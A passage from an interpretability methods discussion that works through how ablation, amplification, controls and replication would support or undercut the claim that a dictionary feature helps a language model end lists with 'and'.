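These results would be good evidence that U helps the model finish lists with "and". The effect is close to the prediction, reverses when U is doubled, and is specific to lists. Ablating all three features causes a drop of 2.0, more than the 1.2 sum of the separate drops, so U and the other two probably compensate for each other in part. The researchers would still not know what U responds to. It might detect the second item in a list, or something less obvious about the rhythm of the sentence.

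If U were no different from its 99 controls, it would have a 1% chance of showing the largest effect. That is not very strict if the researchers test 50 features, because there is about a 40% chance that at least one would show the largest effect by luck. Requiring each feature to pass a second test, with new lists and new controls, would reduce the expected number of false positives from 0.5 to 0.005.

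Now suppose that ablating U changed the lead by only −0.1, that ablating U, V and W had no more effect than ablating three controls, and that doubling U did nothing. These results would count against the proposed function if the experiment was precise enough to detect a change of 0.8. U could still do something else on other prompts.

Some results would not settle the question. If ablating U reduced the lead by 0.9 but disrupted ordinary text just as much, U might have a general role, like the nullspace features, or the ablation might simply have damaged the model. If the lead changed only when the researchers multiplied U by 20, the result would be little evidence of what U does at its normal strength. If they found an effect with one dictionary but no matching feature in another, U might be an artifact of the first dictionary, or the same function might be split among several features in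 the second. Ablating those features together could help distinguish the two explanations.
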